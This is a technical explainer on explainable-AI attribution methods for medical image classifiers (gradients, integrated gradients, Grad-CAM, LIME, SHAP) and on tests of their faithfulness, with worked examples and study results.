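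| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): the logic involved | Controller to the individual | Yes, mainly for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Closest: procedure and principles "actually applied" | Since May 2018; Court ruling of February 2025 |
| BS/AAMI 34971: managing machine learning risks | Manufacturer, within its risk management; voluntary | Not necessarily | No; accepts justification and mitigation | When a manufacturer adopts the standard |

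## How saliency maps and feature scores are calculated

A heat map or a feature ranking is a list of attributions, one number for each pixel, region or clinical variable. Here $f(x)$ is the model's score on an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of part $i$. The common methods define $\phi_i$ differently, and each requires the user to make choices that change the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that they all make assumptions and that anyone reporting a heat map should state them.

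### Plain gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The user picks an output, such as the pneumothorax score, and software works backward through the network to get the derivative for every pixel in one pass:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The map colors each pixel by this number. Some versions keep the sign, and others multiply the gradient by the pixel's value.

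Gradients miss an input's importance where the score is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so the input is given no importance, even though the output depends on nothing else. Similarly, a pneumothorax classifier could rely on an obvious chest drain in an X-ray, but the gradient there would be 0 if making the drain slightly fainter did not change the score.

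Gradient maps of images also often look noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. The result looks cleaner, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, not of the model that produced the score.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat regions by adding up gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input meant to contain no signal, and the software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

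$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, so the user should check that the attributions add up to roughly this difference.

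Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition, but this is a questionable choice for a pneumothorax because air looks dark on an X-ray. A black pixel equals its baseline value, so the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero and the pixel gets no credit, even if the classifier relied on it. The map could therefore highlight a bright chest drain and leave the dark space beyond the edge of the lung nearly blank. Using a blurred film as the baseline, or averaging the results over many real films as baselines, would change what the attributions mean.

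Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each feature gets a score of 1/2. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines, and a clinician can't tell from the finished map which baseline the developer used.

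The case for integrated gradients rests mainly on axioms, which are properties that a good attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an empirical test that distinguished a model's faults from an explanation's faults. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy a particular set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class. But even a sound uniqueness proof doesn't show that these are the properties a clinician needs.

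In the 2017 paper's medical example, a network grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The attributions fell on visible lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside. This is encouraging, but it is only evidence that the attributions are plausible. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

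Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and the last of these layers produces coarse grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where a particular learned pattern appears. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network that turns a 320-by-320-pixel film into 1,024 feature maps, each with 10 by 10 cells. Each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the film, but its value also depends on pixels outside that square because every layer mixes neighboring positions.

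Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map a weight and then add the weighted maps together:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L_c(u,v) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability, $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $u$ and column $v$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to map $k$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Software then enlarges the grid $L_c$ to the size of the film and colors it.

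Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The network averages each map, which gives 1 and 0.5, multiplies the averages by weights of $+1$ and $-1$, and adds the results. The class score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Applying the same weights to the maps themselves gives

$$M = A_1 - A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

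The four cells of $M$ average to $(4 - 2)/4 = 0.5$, which is the class score. Grad-CAM's own weights are $+1/4$ and $-1/4$, because raising one cell by 1 raises the map's average by 1/4. The difference disappears when the software rescales the colors.

ReLU then turns the $-2$ into a 0, so the displayed map has one bright corner and doesn't show the evidence in the opposite corner that halved the score. If $A_2$ had held a 6 instead of a 2, the score would have been $-0.5$, but the displayed map would have looked exactly the same. In a pneumothorax classifier, the second feature map might respond to the lung markings that indicate a skin fold, and the heat map would then omit the network's best evidence against the diagnosis.

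Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the error in locating the labeled object on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This result supports dropping negative values to find a dog in a photo that also contains a cat, but it is a weak reason to drop them when explaining a score, because the negative evidence also contributed to that score.

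The user also chooses the class and the layer. Maps from earlier layers located objects less well, and the paper recommends the last convolutional layer partly because that layer's maps often looked best. Still, Grad-CAM can expose a shortcut. In the same paper, its maps showed that a model trained to tell doctors from nurses was using faces and hairstyles. After the researchers balanced the training images by gender, the maps shifted to features such as white coats and stethoscopes, and the new model did better on a balanced test set.

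### Why the map is not a second opinion

The match between the map's average and the score holds for every network that averages its last feature maps and then applies one linear layer. Such a network computes

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

where $w_{kc}$ is the weight connecting feature map $k$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias, which was zero in the example. Define the class activation map as $M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$. Changing the order of the two sums gives

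$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = Z\,(y_c - b_c)$$

For these networks, Grad-CAM is the class activation map with its negative cells set to zero and the remaining cells divided by $Z$. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight films and found that the two calculations differed by at most 0.00002 on maps whose peak was 31.25.

A clinician can't use a bright map to confirm a high pneumothorax score, because the software computed both from the same features and weights. Whenever the score exceeds the bias, the values of the map's cells add up to a positive number, so at least one cell must be positive and will appear bright, even if the classifier is wrong.

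The identity fixes the total but not where the evidence lies. The same total could come from the edge of the lung or from a marker in the corner of the film, so the location might still help a reader catch errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested one measure of location at three sites, and it added almost nothing beyond what the model's confidence already provided. The identity doesn't hold for their second model, a vision transformer, which divides the film into patches and does not average feature maps at the end.

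### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the network's interior. It changes the input, records the scores and fits a simple model to them:

1. Software divides the film into $d$ patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the film and masks a random selection of patches in each. For each copy, $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked.
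3. It runs the classifier on every copy $x_z$.
4. It finds the numbers $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_d$ that best predict the scores by adding up the visible patches:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. Implementations usually add a penalty to keep the fitted model simple. Each $\phi_i$ estimates how much patch $i$ raises the score in films similar to the original.

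The user chooses the patches, the number of copies, the weights and what replaces a masked patch. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies and set masked patches to zero. If zero means black, a masked patch may look like air, which is what a pneumothorax classifier should detect. The masks are also random, so two runs can produce different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the copies may all fall in a flat region of the model, in which case LIME fails in the same way as a plain gradient.

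### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for the change in score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

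$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a subset that excludes feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The function $v(S)$ gives the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random ordering.

Twenty lab values have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the Shapley values. One method, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and fits the same kind of additive model as LIME, using a particular set of weights $\pi(z)$. If every subset is included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

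The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent, and a model that takes creatinine as an input can't run without a value for it. The user can substitute a fixed reference value or draw values from other patients. But creatinine and urea both tend to rise when the kidneys fail, so changing one alone may create a patient unlike any in the training data. Alternatively, the user can average only over patients who match on the known values. This avoids unrealistic patients but can assign importance to a lab value that the model doesn't use, because it predicts one that the model does use. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, and Sarpong and Commey want every report of Shapley values to state which version it used.

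Neither version gives a stable ranking when correlated features are equally informative. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that for any model that ranks one such feature above the other, an equally accurate model has the opposite ranking. In its experiments, the order flipped between models nearly half the time. A manufacturer that retrained a kidney model could therefore find that urea had replaced creatinine as a "key variable" even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

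### When the methods disagree

Because the methods measure different things, they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlations with them ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists that settling such a disagreement by picking the map that fits their clinical intuition would be confirmation bias.

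Even a score of zero has no common meaning.

| Method | Main choices | What a zero can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Output; whether to keep the sign | The score is flat here, though a larger change might matter |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline; number of steps | The pixel equals the baseline, or its effects along the path cancel |
| Grad-CAM | Class; layer | No evidence, or evidence against the finding |
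| LIME | Patches; masking; number of copies; weights | Masking the patch had no average effect |
| SHAP | Meaning of "absent"; reference data | The feature's effects in different combinations cancel |

### Two models with the same scores

Attributions can also be correct by their own definition and still leave a simple question about the model unanswered. Suppose a film shows both a chest drain and the pleural line. One model flags a film only when both are present, and another flags it when either is.

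| Film shows | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Drain only | 0 | 1 |
| Line only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders of arrival, so the drain's Shapley value is

$$\phi_{\text{drain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{drain}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{line})\big]$$

For the model that needs both, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 0.5$. For the model that needs either, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$. By symmetry, the line also gets 0.5 in each case. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers if the models are written as $x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$.

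Removing the drain drops the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second model's at 1. The first model would therefore miss every untreated pneumothorax, while the second would catch any with a visible line. A clinician or regulator who saw only the scores of 0.5 and 0.5 could not tell which model they had, but could find out by running it once on a film without the drain.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

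Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem is much more general. Their theorem applies under four assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline (or its average over several baselines).
- It is also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
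- The inputs are continuous, and the baseline reaches outside the neighborhood of the input that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to include piecewise-linear functions, which are made of straight segments. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The user sees the attributions and has to decide whether the model has some local behavior, such as a score that rises when a feature increases slightly. Define sensitivity as the probability that the user's rule detects the behavior, for the least favorable model that has it. Define specificity as the probability that the rule correctly reports its absence, for the least favorable model that lacks it. For any rule based on the attributions alone,

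$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, already achieves a total of 1.

The proof relies on the fact that integrated gradients and SHAP compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it. In a rich class of models, one can change how the score behaves near the input and compensate elsewhere so that the attributions stay the same. Neither method is therefore guaranteed, in general, to identify a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, or to show a user what change would alter the output.

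This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still do better than random guessing on real classifiers. Training may produce models that are much better behaved than the worst ones in the class. But a manufacturer that offers SHAP scores as evidence would need some reason to think its own model is one of them. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which isn't complete because it discards negative evidence, but that doesn't make Grad-CAM better.

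Attributions can still be informative about simple models. For a linear model, they show how each feature affects the score. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend this to other models of tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative when they are bounded and can't change too quickly. This gives some support to Rudin's case for readable models, since the explanations are most dependable when the model is already fairly simple.

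*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

A gradient is a derivative, so it also describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and removing a chest drain is a large change. For changes like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods. A manufacturer could edit the drains out of a few hundred films and count how many flags disappear. The main difficulty is making the edits realistic, since a score might fall only because the network was not trained on films with a smudge where the drain used to be.

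## Tests of whether an explanation reflects the model

Researchers have no correct heat map to compare against, so they test heat maps indirectly. They either change the model and see whether the map changes, or change the regions of the image the map highlights and see whether the model's score changes.

### Randomizing the model

The best-known tests of the first kind come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a map that looks the same after someone destroys the weights can't reflect what the network learned. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp transitions in a picture, uses no model, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer could easily mistake the outline of a bird for the reason a network classified the picture as "bird".

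One test replaces the model's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until every layer is random. After each step, software recomputes the saliency map and compares it with the original. A variant randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest intact.

In the other test, researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. The network then does no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

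These tests used networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values at each layer on the way back through the network. It produces crisp, attractive pictures, but in the weight test they hardly changed even when every weight was random.

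Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background stays visible even in an untrained network's map. But randomizing the weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against, a change that a person comparing the two maps by eye could have missed. The rank correlation between the signed maps, which is 1 when both order the pixels identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

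### What the critics found

Later work went after three parts of the weight test: the task, the order of randomization and the measure of similarity.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the task used in the sanity checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so maps of a trained and an untrained network could both be right to highlight it. They built tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, they pasted together two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two lists. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

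This answers the charge that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it doesn't help with tasks where the trained and untrained models produce similar maps. If both maps of a chest film outline the ribs and the heart, the trained model's map may be correct in some sense, but it shows the radiologist nothing about what the classifier learned in training.

The second and third objections come from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that two tests supposed to measure the same property gave opposite results for guided backpropagation. It did badly when they randomized the model, but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients when they blurred the highlighted parts of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the model's score fell.

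Part of the reason is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the layers above them, whether those are trained or random, so a faithful map should give it no importance in either case. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. Since the model had barely changed, a faithful map of it shouldn't change much either.

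The measure of similarity is a problem as well. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps. It multiplies a fraction that compares the patches' average values by one that compares how their values vary together. The second fraction is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B) + k}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + k}$$

where $k$ is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is this fraction. The test reads low similarity as a good sign, so noise gets an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks look a lot like noise, which may be one reason they did so well in 2018.

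Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. Another drops the comparison of maps and asks how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, $e$ the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the randomized model. Under this version guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 ranking. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below a map of pure random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also graded the tests themselves for reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the averages for all three versions fell between about 0.52 and 0.74. The repairs usually helped, but not by much.

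The order in which layers are randomized can greatly change the result for a single method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains how similar a model considers two items, reports a correlation at the fourth layer of 0.02 when layers were randomized from the top, −0.18 when they were randomized from the bottom, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomized.

The randomization test remains useful as a yes-or-no check. Binder and colleagues accept the original principle that a change in the model's behavior should change the explanation, but they would use the test only to detect whether it does. A map that stays the same after complete randomization is unsuitable for any purpose that depends on what the model learned. Among maps that do change, a larger change is little evidence of a better map. The yes-or-no check is also easy to pass, since all ten methods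 that Hedström and colleagues tested passed it, including guided backpropagation.

Researchers still use the randomization test, but more carefully. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks that model the Earth system, repeats the randomization with five random seeds and also compares each map with the raw input. That comparison would expose a method that merely reproduces the input.

### Deleting what the map highlights

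The other family of tests leaves the model alone and alters the image. In a deletion test, software removes the pixels or patches that the map ranks highest, a few percent at a time, and records the model's confidence $p$ at each step. If $x^{(t)}$ is the image after removing the top fraction $t$, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p\big(x^{(t)}\big)\,dt$$

In a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first, a lower score is better because it means the model's confidence fell early. An insertion test instead starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher score is better. If the pneumothorax classifier relies on the chest drain, a map that ranks the drain first should do well on both tests.

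However, software that removes a pixel has to put something in its place, and the network may react to the filler. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in a large test set. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged photographs, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

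Their solution was to retrain every time, a procedure they named remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average color, and repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
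4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The better the map, the more accuracy should fall.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show the effect of retraining. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information, and they deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones as the most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 useless features, 75% of the total.

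Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings or an edge filter on three large collections of photographs. Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, one by averaging the squared attributions and the other by taking the variance of the attributions, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did not. Guided backpropagation has therefore failed one test, outperformed the gradient methods on a second and done no better than chance on a third.

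ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is a different model from the one the map describes. This weakness matters a great deal for shortcuts. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on chest drains and the map correctly shows this. ROAR removes the drains and trains a new classifier, which may learn to find the pleural line instead and score almost as well. The accurate map would then look useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can go undetected in this way, and they expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last of them is removed. ROAR therefore works for judging which pixels carry information about the disease, but an auditor wants to know what this particular classifier used.

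### How the filler decides the result

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map leads the software to blank out the object, but the position of the blank area still reveals the answer, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. Similarly, a drain-shaped hole in a chest film would let the retrained network infer that the patient had a drain.

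The leak was large. Using a collection of small photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white outlines of the removed areas. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's outlines, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

Their alternative, remove-and-debias (ROAD), fills in the removed pixels so that the gaps are hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where several missing pixels touch, the software solves for all of them together. The result looks more like an ordinary picture, so the original network can classify it without retraining, which cuts computation by about 99%.

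A sound test should rank methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important. With a fixed filler and retraining, the two rankings of eight methods were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. One smoothed version of integrated gradients was the best of its group in one order and the worst in the other. With the new filler, the correlation rose to 0.61, a big improvement that still leaves plenty of disagreement.

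Under ROAD, a map's score can still improve when the map doesn't describe the model any better. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map describe the model better. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

The probable cause is the shape of the removed area. When Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy. When they deleted half as one random rectangle, accuracy was 28%. Neither deletion used any information about the model. A method that produces large smooth blobs may therefore score well because of their shape, which is a reason for caution about good deletion scores for coarse maps in general.

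### The breast MRI study

Most of these experiments used photographs of birds, food and household objects, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* ran deletion and insertion tests on 3D breast scans. Its dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts, labeled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and the researchers kept 116 for testing. Their classifier cuts each scan into slices, extracts features from each slice with a vision transformer, and combines the slices with a second transformer. Its performance was mediocre, with an accuracy of 57% and an AUROC of 0.73 averaged over the three classes, though its AUROC for malignant cases was 0.81.

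The comparison covered seven methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the network's attention weights, so they give the same map whichever diagnosis the user asks about. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients of a chosen diagnosis. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with internal features. HiResCAM multiplies each feature by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM averages the gradients first.

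The researchers then deleted patches in steps of 5% with four kinds of filler. "Black" and "white" were values 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. The third filler was the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, paints nothing. It blocks the patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so that the network computes its answer without it. These were the deletion scores for some of the methods that target a diagnosis, where lower is better:

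| Map | Black | White | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With the black filler, none of the methods clearly beat chance. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than a random ranking, and even the best method's confidence interval overlapped with the random one. With attention masking, all of the methods in the table beat the random ranking comfortably, although the maps and the model were the same. Black patches apparently disturbed the network so much that their location hardly mattered.

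The ranking also depended on how the test was run. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, and they tied under attention masking. On the first 30% of deletions, which remove the most highlighted regions, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117 (lower is better). On insertion, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621 (higher is better). These gaps are small relative to the confidence intervals, so I would treat the two as equal, and the study gives no general reason to prefer either.

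A fairer comparison produced a bigger reversal. Attention maps can't target a specific diagnosis, so the researchers also built versions of the gradient methods that average over all three diagnoses. Under attention masking, this change worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of any method except the random ranking, while plain last-layer attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead had come from targeting a specific diagnosis.

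Attention masking is the study's preferred method because it removes a patch from the calculation instead of replacing it with something odd. That seems right, although a network trained on complete scans may still behave unusually when half the patches are missing. The results also come from only one dataset and one architecture. In an earlier study on 2D medical images, Barekatain and Glocker also favored Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, but they compared only those two kinds of explanation.

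### Four criteria for radiology

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, had already put saliency maps through a broader set of checks. They tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia, against four criteria:

- **Localization:** whether the map falls on the abnormality that experts marked.
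- **Sensitivity to weight randomization:** the test from 2018.
- **Repeatability:** whether two networks of the same design, trained separately, give similar maps.
- **Reproducibility:** whether networks of different designs give similar maps.

All eight methods failed at least one criterion. Five failed the randomization test on the pneumothorax films, but only two failed it on the pneumonia films. That difference fits Yona and Greenfeld's criticism that the test's result depends on the task as well as the method.

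The last two criteria don't measure faithfulness. Two classifiers trained separately may rely on different features, one on drains and the other on the pleural line, and faithful maps of them should then disagree. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable even though its output doesn't depend on the model. Still, a hospital has good reason to care about repeatability. If a routine software update moves the highlighted region while the diagnosis stays the same, radiologists will reasonably wonder what the earlier map showed.

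Later medical studies have mostly repeated parts of this program. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which introduced the breast study's architecture, had a radiologist rate 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to its core. The conventional network was the baseline for the paper's own design, so Grad-CAM may perform better elsewhere. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found that maps for glaucoma in retinal photographs agreed with medical criteria on the researchers' own data but not on images from other sources, where the networks were also less accurate.

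### Changing the map without changing the answer

An adversary can also alter a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues cite early attacks by two groups, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites later work by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues showing that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its map. The attacker usually chooses a target map and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to move the real map toward it, with a penalty for any change in the model's score. The film looks the same and gets the same diagnosis, but the map highlights a different area.

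This is possible because a score can stay almost level while its slope swings wildly. Take a model with one input and the score

$$f(x) = \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon), \qquad f'(x) = \cos(x/\varepsilon)$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. At $x = 0$ the score is 0 and the gradient is $+1$. At $x = \pi\varepsilon$, a step of about 0.003, the score is again 0 and the gradient is $-1$. A gradient map would report that the input strongly supports the finding in the first case and strongly opposes it in the second. Both reports are correct as derivatives, so in a narrow sense the map is faithful both times. It is just no use as a reason.

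Some methods can produce a different explanation even when nothing relevant to the model has changed. Hooker and colleagues describe a test for this by Kindermans and colleagues. Suppose a hospital's software adds a constant $c$ to the brightness of every pixel, and the manufacturer adjusts the network to cancel it, so that every film gets the same score as before. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the plain gradient is still $w_i$. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value now gives $w_i(x_i + c)$ instead of $w_i x_i$, so its explanation changes. The explanation from integrated gradients also changes if the user keeps the baseline at zero, but not if the user shifts the baseline by $c$ too.

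Deliberate tampering with heat maps is probably not a hospital's most pressing security worry, and ordinary scanner noise usually won't have the same effect as a carefully designed change. A manufacturer can test the effect of ordinary noise by adding small, realistic disturbances to a few hundred films and measuring how much the maps shift. This is roughly the stability check that Lago and colleagues put first in their sequence. It can rule out an erratic map, but it can't show that a map reflects the model, because an edge detector would also do well on it and its output doesn't depend on the model.

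### What a pass is worth

Passing the randomization test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. If a map that passes is flipped left to right, the flipped map changes exactly as much as the original when the weights are randomized. It therefore passes with the same rank correlation, even though it points to the wrong lung.

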